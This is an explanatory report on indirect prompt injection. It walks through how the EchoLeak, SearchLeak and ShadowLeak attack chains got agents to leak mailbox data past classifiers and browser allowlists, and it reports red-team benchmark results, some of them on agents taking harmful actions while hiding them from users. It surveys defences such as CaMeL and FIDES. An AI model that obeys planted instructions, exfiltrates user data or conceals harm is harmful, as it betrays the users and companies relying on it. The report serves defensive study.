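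The only known data leaks through EchoLeak were demonstrations by the researchers who found it, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they describe it as the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The finders' advance was to get past so many controls without asking the victim to open a particular document or follow a link.

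### Microsoft's defences, and which of them rely on a model

A month after the disclosure, Microsoft published an account of how it defends against indirect prompt injection. The company assumes that some injections will get through.

Spotlighting, the marking of untrusted text described earlier, comes from a March 2024 paper by Microsoft researchers. Its three forms differ in how easy they are to add, how well they prevent injection and how much they disturb the task. Re-encoding a document, for example, makes it look unlike anything the user typed, but the model must decode it before starting the task. With all three forms, the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

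Prompt Shields also relies on a model, a classifier trained on known injection methods in several languages. Microsoft keeps updating it. When it flags something, the application has to block the prompt or take some other action. Ravia argues that such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce and injections can vary widely in topic, tone and phrasing.

Detection is also useful after an attack is blocked, because the attacker may try again. Microsoft says Copilot used to block the injections it recognised without showing them to customers' security teams. An attacker whose first ten emails failed could send an eleventh without the customer knowing about any of them. Microsoft has since connected Copilot to Defender, its monitoring product.

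Permissions do not depend on a model's judgement. Copilot can open only what the employee can open, and a company can label sensitive files and forbid Copilot to summarise them. During EchoLeak, the basic permission limit worked as intended but didn't prevent the leak, because the employee was entitled to see everything that leaked. The limit does restrict how much can leak, though an employee may have access to more than anyone intended. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork inherits access to everything ever shared with the user, including through Teams groups the user should have left long ago.

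Fixed blocks on the routes by which data could leave do not need a model either. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that images in an answer could leak data, Microsoft blocked that route and certain untrusted links. Other risky actions require the user's consent. Copilot can draft an email, for example, but the employee has to send it. Microsoft's researchers have also designed FIDES, a system that uses information-flow control to enforce such limits more generally.

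Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists the drawbacks of these measures: delay, extra computation, wrongly blocked actions and the work of maintaining several layers across different teams.

### SearchLeak and other assistants

Microsoft says that when someone reports a flaw, it fixes the flaw and looks for variants. A second Copilot leak a year later suggests that this search was incomplete. *SearchLeak* (2026), the security company Varonis' account of its own finding, describes an attack chain that began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated text inside the link as instructions, searched the employee's mailbox and placed what it found in the address of an image.

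Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. Anthropic's weapons filter avoids this problem by checking Claude's answer at every token.

The browser rules then failed in nearly the same way as before. They allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and a Bing image service contacted the attacker's server. Bing was already on the list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025, but Microsoft had not closed this route after EchoLeak.

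Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for SearchLeak, rates the flaw critical, reports no exploitation and says that Microsoft has fully mitigated it. SearchLeak's severity score is 6.5 out of 10, while Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3. Most of that gap comes from differences in how Microsoft scored the two flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak 7.5, using the same settings that Microsoft later used for SearchLeak, except that SearchLeak requires a click. With those settings, requiring a click lowers the score by one point. Microsoft reached 9.3 for EchoLeak by also counting effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk to data integrity.

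Other companies' assistants have had similar flaws. Varonis reports a one-click leak in an assistant from the workplace software company Atlassian. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. An email with hidden instructions made the agent collect private data from the inbox and send it out. The attack succeeded every time in the researchers' controlled tests.

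ShadowLeak's outgoing request came from the service's own servers, not the user's browser. Browser rules like Microsoft's could therefore not have stopped it, and a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. Outgoing data has to be blocked where it leaves, which for a hosted agent is usually a place only the provider controls.

### Two new controls on incoming mail

In 2026 Microsoft began offering customers two further defences against malicious email, and they work very differently.

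The first is meant to detect injections before they reach the mailbox. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026) announced it in July as part of Defender for Office 365, the company's email security service. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the service treats an email containing an injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it. The feature is on by default for customers with the more expensive Plan 2 licence. It was in public preview that summer and due for general release in early September, but Microsoft revised the timetable on 2 September.

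Shared mailboxes are a likely gap, since a company that licenses only its employees' own mailboxes may leave them unprotected. Many shared mailboxes accept mail from outside, and Copilot can read them if the employee has access. Quarantine also makes false positives more disruptive than they were inside Copilot. A mistake by Copilot's own filter affects only one answer, but when a genuine email is quarantined, the employee can't read it until someone releases it.

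The second defence, the administrator setting that did not exist in 2025, keeps all external email out of Copilot's answers. Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* explains that the setting compares the sender's domain with the company's own domains, so it doesn't rely on a model to detect malicious messages. It also covers email that arrived before the company turned it on. It would have stopped EchoLeak regardless of how the attacker worded the email.

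The rule makes Copilot much less useful to anyone whose work comes in by email. A salesperson could no longer ask Copilot what a customer had requested, and an accounts clerk could not have it summarise a dispute with a supplier. Perhaps that is why Microsoft leaves the rule off by default. According to itelio's *Microsoft Purview*, a copy of Microsoft's notice, the rollout was to run from June to August 2026. Because the rule looks only at the sender's domain, it would presumably also let through a malicious message forwarded by a colleague.

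The sender rule is the better choice for employees who handle the most sensitive material. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) points out that an attack on an executive could be especially serious, because Copilot can access everything the executive can. An administrator can apply the rule to selected users, so a company could use it for its finance director and keep the recognition-based filter for the sales team.

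### Why the layers failed together, and what closing the exit adds

The earlier calculation for independent layers applies to attacks that are not tailored to the defences. The EchoLeak researchers analysed the product and worked around its defences one at a time. They found wording that passed the classifier, then a form of link that passed the filter, then an approved service that would carry the data. They combined these into a single attack designed to pass every layer. The number of layers mainly affected how long this took.

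The layers were quite different, so they did not share a blind spot like the one Yang found between AI judges. Diversity helps against an attack that nobody has tailored to the defences, but much less against a patient attacker who can test one layer at a time. This is especially true when every customer uses the same service, because one working attack chain may succeed against all of them.

Nobody can list every sentence that might mislead a model, but the browser policy Ravia published had only about thirty distinct entries. An engineer can check whether any service on such a list will contact an address supplied by a stranger. Varonis recommends this review, along with cleaning Copilot's output before the browser displays any of it. If an exit is properly closed, new kinds of injection can't send data out through it either.

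Reddy and Gujral list the defences they expect to stop each step of an attack like EchoLeak, though they did not test them. They expect strict browser rules and lists of approved addresses to stop the automatic leak. They rate both labelling outside text and using only internal sources by default as insufficient. But elsewhere in the paper they say that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. That is right for EchoLeak, since the model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives. Their rating of internal-only sources as insufficient is a better guide to SearchLeak, where the instructions came through a link and a rule about senders would have had no effect.

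A company therefore has reason to restrict both what reaches the model and what data can leave. Even if no data can leave, a malicious email can still corrupt Copilot's answers. For example, it could make Copilot give an employee the attacker's bank details instead of a supplier's, and the employee would then send the money to the attacker.

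## How often hidden instructions succeed: public attack competitions and benchmarks

The EchoLeak researchers spent about three months working out how one product worked before they had an email that got through. Their result showed that the attack was possible, but not how often an ordinary attempt succeeds or whether another model would have resisted. To estimate success rates, researchers let many people, or an automated attacker, try injections against agents in test environments and count the successes. Published rates range from 0% to over 90%, sometimes for the same model. Most of the variation comes from who wrote the attacks, how many tries they had and what counted as success.

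### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to break AI models for prize money. For its Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, it worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for a share of $40,000 made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

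Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through an agent's task for a user. The participant could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for, but controlled only one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a code file. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent mail, and the participant wrote a marketing email meant to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In others, a coding agent had a bug to fix, and the participant tried to make it insert a backdoor.

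An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent took the specified action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of the injection or the harm. Software checked the action, and an AI judge then scored the reply. In most scenarios, therefore, an agent that carried out the attacker's instruction and then told the user about it counted as having withstood the attack. Seven scenarios used only the software check, and two used only the judge.

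Because of this rule, the published rates understate how often the models took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also satisfied the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied the judge in about 24% of the attempts where it took the action, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the action in about 2% of all attempts.

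Those two models mark the ends of the range. Attacks on Anthropic's smaller models succeeded 1.0% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.1% on agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.5% on coding agents. Not every model followed this order. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when operating a screen, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded.

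Despite a low success rate per attempt, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes also rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues seem to go too far in calling their rates an upper bound for an attacker who gets one message in. They reason that real attackers seldom see the conversation or know which tools the agent has, but an expert with less information might well beat the average. The average includes the failures of beginners, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants also submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest count as failures.

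After the contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attack built against a strong model will often work on a weaker one, so a company gains little by hiding which model it uses.

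CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that these shared attacks may exploit common weaknesses in how models follow instructions. It also recommends such competitions as a way for customers to compare models. The thirteen models tested in this one are now old, but Gray Swan has continued to hold competitions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week bounty for injections against production agent harnesses.

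### Training models to rank instructions

More capable models in the contest were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for resisting attacks than its general ability.

The most relevant part of that training teaches a model to rank instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes a method that ranks the developer's system prompt highest, the user's messages next, and text returned by tools lowest. The researchers wrote training examples with instructions at different levels. When a lower instruction is compatible with a higher one, as when the system prompt asks for a poem and the user wants it in Spanish, the model learns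 to follow both. When they conflict, the researchers train the model to give the answer it would have given without the lower instruction.

For web pages and tool results, they used a cruder rule and treated every instruction as a conflict. The model learns to complete the user's task as if the injected instruction weren't there. This is appropriate for a planted instruction to forward the user's inbox, but not for set-up steps in a project's documentation, which users often want the model to follow.

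The method also depends on the harness labelling each piece of text correctly. Training a model to distrust tool results doesn't help if a stranger's text is labelled as the user's. One of the benchmarks below ran into this problem.

### AgentDojo and LivePI: measuring usefulness as well as security

AgentDojo, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, tests both whether agents resist injected instructions and whether they can still do useful work. It gives agents 97 ordinary office and personal tasks, such as handling email or paying a bill, and runs them with and without injections in the data. It reports how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, how many it still completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met. A test that counted only attacks would give a perfect score to a useless agent that refused to act on anything it read. Measuring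 task completion as well reveals when a defence reduces successful attacks by making the agent much worse at its tasks.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested attacks on an agent connected to real services, rather than simulated ones like AgentDojo's. The researchers installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on a rented server. They gave it working test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 attacks with five goals: stealing wallet details, switching off the firewall, running an unknown script, forwarding a summary of the inbox and transferring cryptocurrency. An AI judge graded the outcomes, and the researchers checked concrete effects such as sent emails and transaction records.

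| Model running OpenClaw | All 169 attacks | Group chats (15) | Email (50) | Local files (50) | Code repositories (4) | Web tutorials (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% |

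Every group-chat attack worked on every model, even when the attacker wasn't allowed to message the agent directly. Zhao and colleagues traced this to the OpenClaw harness, which gave messages from anyone in the group the same label as messages from the user, though it labeled tool results differently. Group-chat attacks account for 15 of the 18 successes against Opus 4.6. Without them, the attack success rate against that model would have been about 2%. The remedy is to change OpenClaw rather than improve the model.

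The totals also depend on the mix of cases. Email, local files and web tutorials account for 150 of the 169 cases, because the researchers could use ten styles of attack on each. Only four cases involve repositories. The same agents would have had higher rates on a benchmark with more repositories and fewer tutorials.

Zhao and colleagues then added a defence with two layers. The first searches incoming text for known signs of an injection before the model reads it. The second examines each tool call the model proposes and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. This second layer applies fixed rules to the tool, the values passed to the tool, the first layer's warnings and the session history, so it can allow a command that lists files but block one that sends a password elsewhere. Besides the general rules, the researchers wrote seven for this set-up, covering things like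 the wallet's recovery phrase.

Zhao and colleagues tested the defence only with GPT-5.3-Codex, where the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. They also ran 123 harmless tasks to see how often the defence interrupted them. Of the agent's 899 tool calls in those tasks, the defence held eight for review and blocked one. That is 1% of calls, though nine interruptions over 123 tasks could mean that about one task in fourteen stalls. They did not report how many tasks the agent finished with and without the defence, so their measure of usefulness is narrower than AgentDojo's. Many of the tools in the harmless tasks also fell outside the seven special rules, and a company with more to protect would see more interruptions.

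In the 0% figure, an attack counts as stopped once the call is waiting for a person, who might still approve it. More importantly, the researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and then tested them on the same attacks. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the rules provide general protection.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

Attackers adjust an attack until it works on the system they are targeting. Testers who later reuse the same text on a different system learn whether that system has the same weakness, but not whether it has others. Its developer may also have trained it on similar examples by then. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add attacks, but anyone who runs only the supplied ones is using text that defenders have had two years to study.

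In replays of attacks from the Gray Swan contest, those that had beaten Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten a Claude model worked again on the same model at least half the time. A tester with only the Qwen attacks would have declared Opus 4.5 immune. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found more generally that defences with reported attack success rates near zero on fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

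Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, use a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's contests. Gray Swan selected these attacks because they also worked well on models other than the ones they were written for. Anthropic reports scores only for models that contestants had not attacked, because a model does worse against attacks tailored to it. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that every score measures resistance to attacks designed for other models.

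Anthropic runs a harder test with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained the latest version against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new models. The final column below shows results with added probes, which check tool outputs for injected instructions before the model acts on those outputs.

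| Model, 2026 | Fixed attacks: success on 1st attempt | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: share of all attempts | Trained attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 0.6% | 6.5% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 0.4% | 4.8% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

The fixed set also covers agents that call tools or operate a screen, but the gap is just as wide in coding alone, where the fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time even with 15 attempts. Changing only the attacker has a similar effect. On the same number of coding scenarios, the previous version of Shade succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5, and the new version succeeded in 90.9%.

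Even a fixed benchmark gives a different answer when someone refreshes it. In July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5 fell to 2.0% of the Gray Swan attacks within 15 attempts. By September Anthropic's report had taken in nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the figure for the same model was 4.8%. (The later run also included requests that Anthropic's filters had passed to an older model, which may account for some of the rise.)

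Those filters had a large effect on Fable 5.1's result against Shade. They sent about 64% of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, where attacks must have succeeded nearly nine times out of ten. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. On the fixed benchmark, however, four of the five successful attacks were against Fable 5.1 directly. Shade's 2,826 failures also don't establish that Fable 5.1 is immune, because Shade had trained on that model's predecessors.

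Other developers have published less than Anthropic. In a mid-2026 comparison, the news site VentureBeat found no injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models and only one score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, based on known attacks and with no figures for repeated attempts. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6, which show few failures when the attack comes through the chat and more when it comes through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's numbers are alarming partly because it looked harder for failures, so a customer who picks the developer with the lowest published rate might be choosing the one that ran the easiest test.

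### What a low rate is worth

Attack success rates have fallen fairly steadily as developers have released new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. On the newer benchmark, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5% within 15 attempts, and the rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 were lower still. The fall is clearest for agents that operate a screen. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards succeeded on the first attempt in 17.8% of cases and by the 200th in 78.6%. In September, a version of Shade trained on the test cases succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts.

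Retrying also helped attackers less than it would have if each attempt were independent. For Opus 4.5, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be over 99%, but the actual rate was 63%. Anthropic says its harshest tests are unrealistic because a real attacker knows the target's set-up in less detail and risks detection with each attempt.

In June, Willison (2026) commented on a test in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. Willison wrote that training models to resist injections does seem to make attacks much harder to pull off, but still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.05% for attempts of the same kind. It would not show what a more sophisticated attacker could do, which was Willison's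 objection. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The critics have the stronger argument where serious harm is possible, because an average success rate hides how much attacks vary. Most injections never work on a given strong model, but a few work more than half the time. A rate of 0.1% is therefore a better measure of how long an attacker must search for a working injection than of how dangerous that injection is once found. Attackers can also search without alerting the victim, by subscribing to the same product and testing injections on their own account, where only the provider could notice.

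A lower success rate still makes the search for a working injection longer and more expensive, and means that old attacks copied from the internet are less likely to work. That is a good reason to prefer one model to another for an assistant whose mistakes the user can see and undo, but a low rate alone doesn't justify letting an agent make payments. A company considering that would need to know what would happen if an injection succeeded, which these rates don't measure.

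## Rules enforced outside the model: CaMeL and information-flow control

Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that anything an agent can do at a user's request could also happen through a prompt injection or a mistake by the model. The surrounding software therefore has to limit what a fooled model can do.

The best-known design for such software is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal, in which the model that controls the tools never reads untrusted text and a second model, which has no tools, reads it instead. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed the design as an exception to years of "alarmingly little progress".

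### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. People from outside the company who attended the meeting can edit the notes.

CaMeL gives this request to a *privileged* model, which sees the user's words and a description of the tools but no files. The model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. In plain English, the program might be:

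1. Open the notes of the last meeting.
2. Extract Bob's email address from the notes.
3. Extract the name of the document Bob requested.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
5. Email the document to that address.

An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For steps 2 and 3 it passes the notes to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, and stores the answers as variables. The privileged model can refer to these variables by name but never sees their contents.

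The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. Here, the address's tag shows that it came from the notes, and the document's tag lists the people with access to it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the call, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

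Suppose an outside participant adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the whole project folder. In an ordinary agent, the model would read this line while choosing its next action. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can at most give a wrong address or document name. It can't cause the folder to be forwarded, because the program has no step for that and nothing in the notes can add one.

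A subtler attacker might replace Bob's address with their own. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, because the program is still correct and step 5 would email the document to the attacker. The policy has to stop it. If the policy allows a document to go only to people who can already open it, the interpreter will refuse to send the email because the attacker's address is not on the document's access list.

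Another policy, one of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules, forbids sending a message to any address that came from an untrusted source. This would block emails to the planted address, but also to Bob's real one, which comes from the same notes. The rule about readers allows the real address only if Bob already has access to the document. People often email a document because the recipient doesn't have access, and in that case the user would have to approve the email.

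### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's central guarantee as *control-flow integrity*, which means that the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan based on trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it cannot add a new branch. For example, if the plan says "if there is a meeting request, create an event", untrusted data can determine whether the agent creates the event. Unlike a low attack success rate, this guarantee does not weaken when an attacker finds better wording or tries a thousand times.

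The guarantee doesn't cover false content. If the attacker changes the document's name in the notes, Bob may receive a different file that he is allowed to read. If the user asks for a summary of the notes, the attacker can distort it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this kind of harm. They also warn that if a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, CaMeL tags it incorrectly, because it trusts whatever the user types.

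Information can also leak indirectly. An outsider who can see whether an action took place, or whether the program stopped with an error, may be able to infer something about the private data that the outcome depended on. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system.

The software that enforces the rules can have flaws too. When the privileged model's program fails, CaMeL gives the model the error message and lets it try again. That message may depend on untrusted data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that this retry loop lies outside the part of CaMeL that checks policies, so each new attempt starts with no record that untrusted data may have influenced it. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

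According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within the scope of its guarantee succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

The loss can be much larger than seven percentage points for some kinds of work. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with its policies enforced, about half as many as without them. Policies can also be too narrow, since CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. For example, a security team may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might analyse an alert at length before detecting that the plan has no approval step. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the entire plan before it starts and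 sending any violation back to the planner for repair.

### When one agent gives instructions to another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no security policies turned on, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the applicant database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages.

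The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. This did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user, so the messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and preserves the tags. Across five models on their extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents, so anyone relying on the benchmark alone could easily have missed the gap.

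### FIDES: tracking trust while the agent works

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose its next step as it goes, while software tracks the data it has used. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe two labels for each piece of data, one for integrity (whether to trust it) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is. Only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If Ana, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev another, the readers of a summary of both are

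{Ana, Bob, Carla} ∩ {Bob, Carla, Dev} = {Bob, Carla}.

FIDES can enforce two basic policies. One permits a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. The other permits data to be sent only if every recipient is authorised to read it. A developer can relax the first policy, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

Under these rules, an ordinary agent that reads one stranger's email can do very little afterwards, because its whole context is now untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, and shows the model only trusted results. The model can still get information from a variable by sending a query to a quarantined model whose answer is restricted. If the user wants the agent to check the inbox and schedule any requested meeting, for example, the query might be whether there is a meeting request,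 with only "yes" or "no" allowed as the answer. A one-bit answer leaves an attacker almost no room to give instructions, but the attacker can still make the answer wrong or supply false meeting details.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The bottom row shows how many tasks have steps that depend on what the agent reads during the task.

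| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policies enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Tasks with steps that depend on what is read | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With policies, none succeeded against either agent, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that the policies allowed. The policies therefore provided the security, and hiding data in variables mainly restored some of the usefulness lost to the policies. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, restored more, raising the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

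Many of the remaining failures were deliberate. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the policies are meant to prevent. The restricted answers might help with some of these tasks, but Costa and colleagues left them out of the test.

### Letting the user name a trusted source

A user who asks an agent to do what Alice's email says has chosen to trust Alice. A rule that treats every email as untrusted overrides that choice. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the request to decide which sources the agent may rely on for that task. Before the agent opens any outside content, a model reads the request and sets a rule for each sensitive value, such as a payment recipient. The rule may require the value to come from the user's own words, a protected record such as the bank's list of past transactions, or a sender the user named. Ordinary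 software then checks that the value appears in one of the permitted sources, using the mail system's authentication to confirm the sender.

ROPE restricts values and not the order of steps, so the agent can change its plan as it learns more. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with many tasks that require this, a GPT-4o-mini agent with ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. With three other defences that restrict an agent's actions, it completed between 6.7% and 18.3%. Without a defence, it completed only 46.7%, and about half of the attacks succeeded. ROPE still depends on the user choosing well, and would presumably follow a malicious payment instruction sent by someone who had broken into Alice's account.

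### Simpler patterns for narrower agents

Many agents do only one job and don't need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
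|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the data in a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and returns only a restricted answer | Get a file wrongly marked as an invoice, for example |
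| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only as named variables | Corrupt the contents of a variable |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the data the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

The last pattern guards against attacks by the user. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the chatbot first turns the request into a database search. The software then removes the customer's words from the model's input, so the model writes the quote from the search results alone.

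Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend making agents less general, which is easy for a customer service bot with three possible actions but much harder for an assistant that people buy because it can do many different tasks.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. In a single session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the company should check them in some other reliable way.

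The rule is based on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property includes changing things as well as sending data out, so it covers both damage and theft.

The request to send Bob a document involves all three properties. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a person would have to approve the email even if the notes were accurate and Bob already had access to the document. CaMeL could send the email without asking, because it checks the particular address and document. But a team can apply the Rule of Two in an afternoon, without labelling data or writing an interpreter.

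The rule is meant to prevent only the most serious consequences of injection. An agent with no private data could still post spam if an attacker told it to. Meta also acknowledges that users may approve a warning without reading it.

### Telling the model a rule and enforcing it

A company could also write its policy into the model's instructions and hope that the model follows it. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with enforcement by a system that sits between an agent and its tools. The system checks whether the user's task justifies each action, its target and its likely effect. It lets web pages and documents give the agent information but never lets them authorise an action.

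They tested GPT-5.4-mini on 150 tasks in areas such as finance, law and software. In 50 tasks the user asked for something harmful, in another 50 the harmful instruction came from elsewhere, and the remaining 50 were harmless. Attack success rates are shares of the 100 malicious tasks, and useful completion is the share of the 50 harmless tasks that the agent finished.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
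|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the model's instructions | 17% | 86% |
| Policy enforced on tool calls | 4% | 75% |

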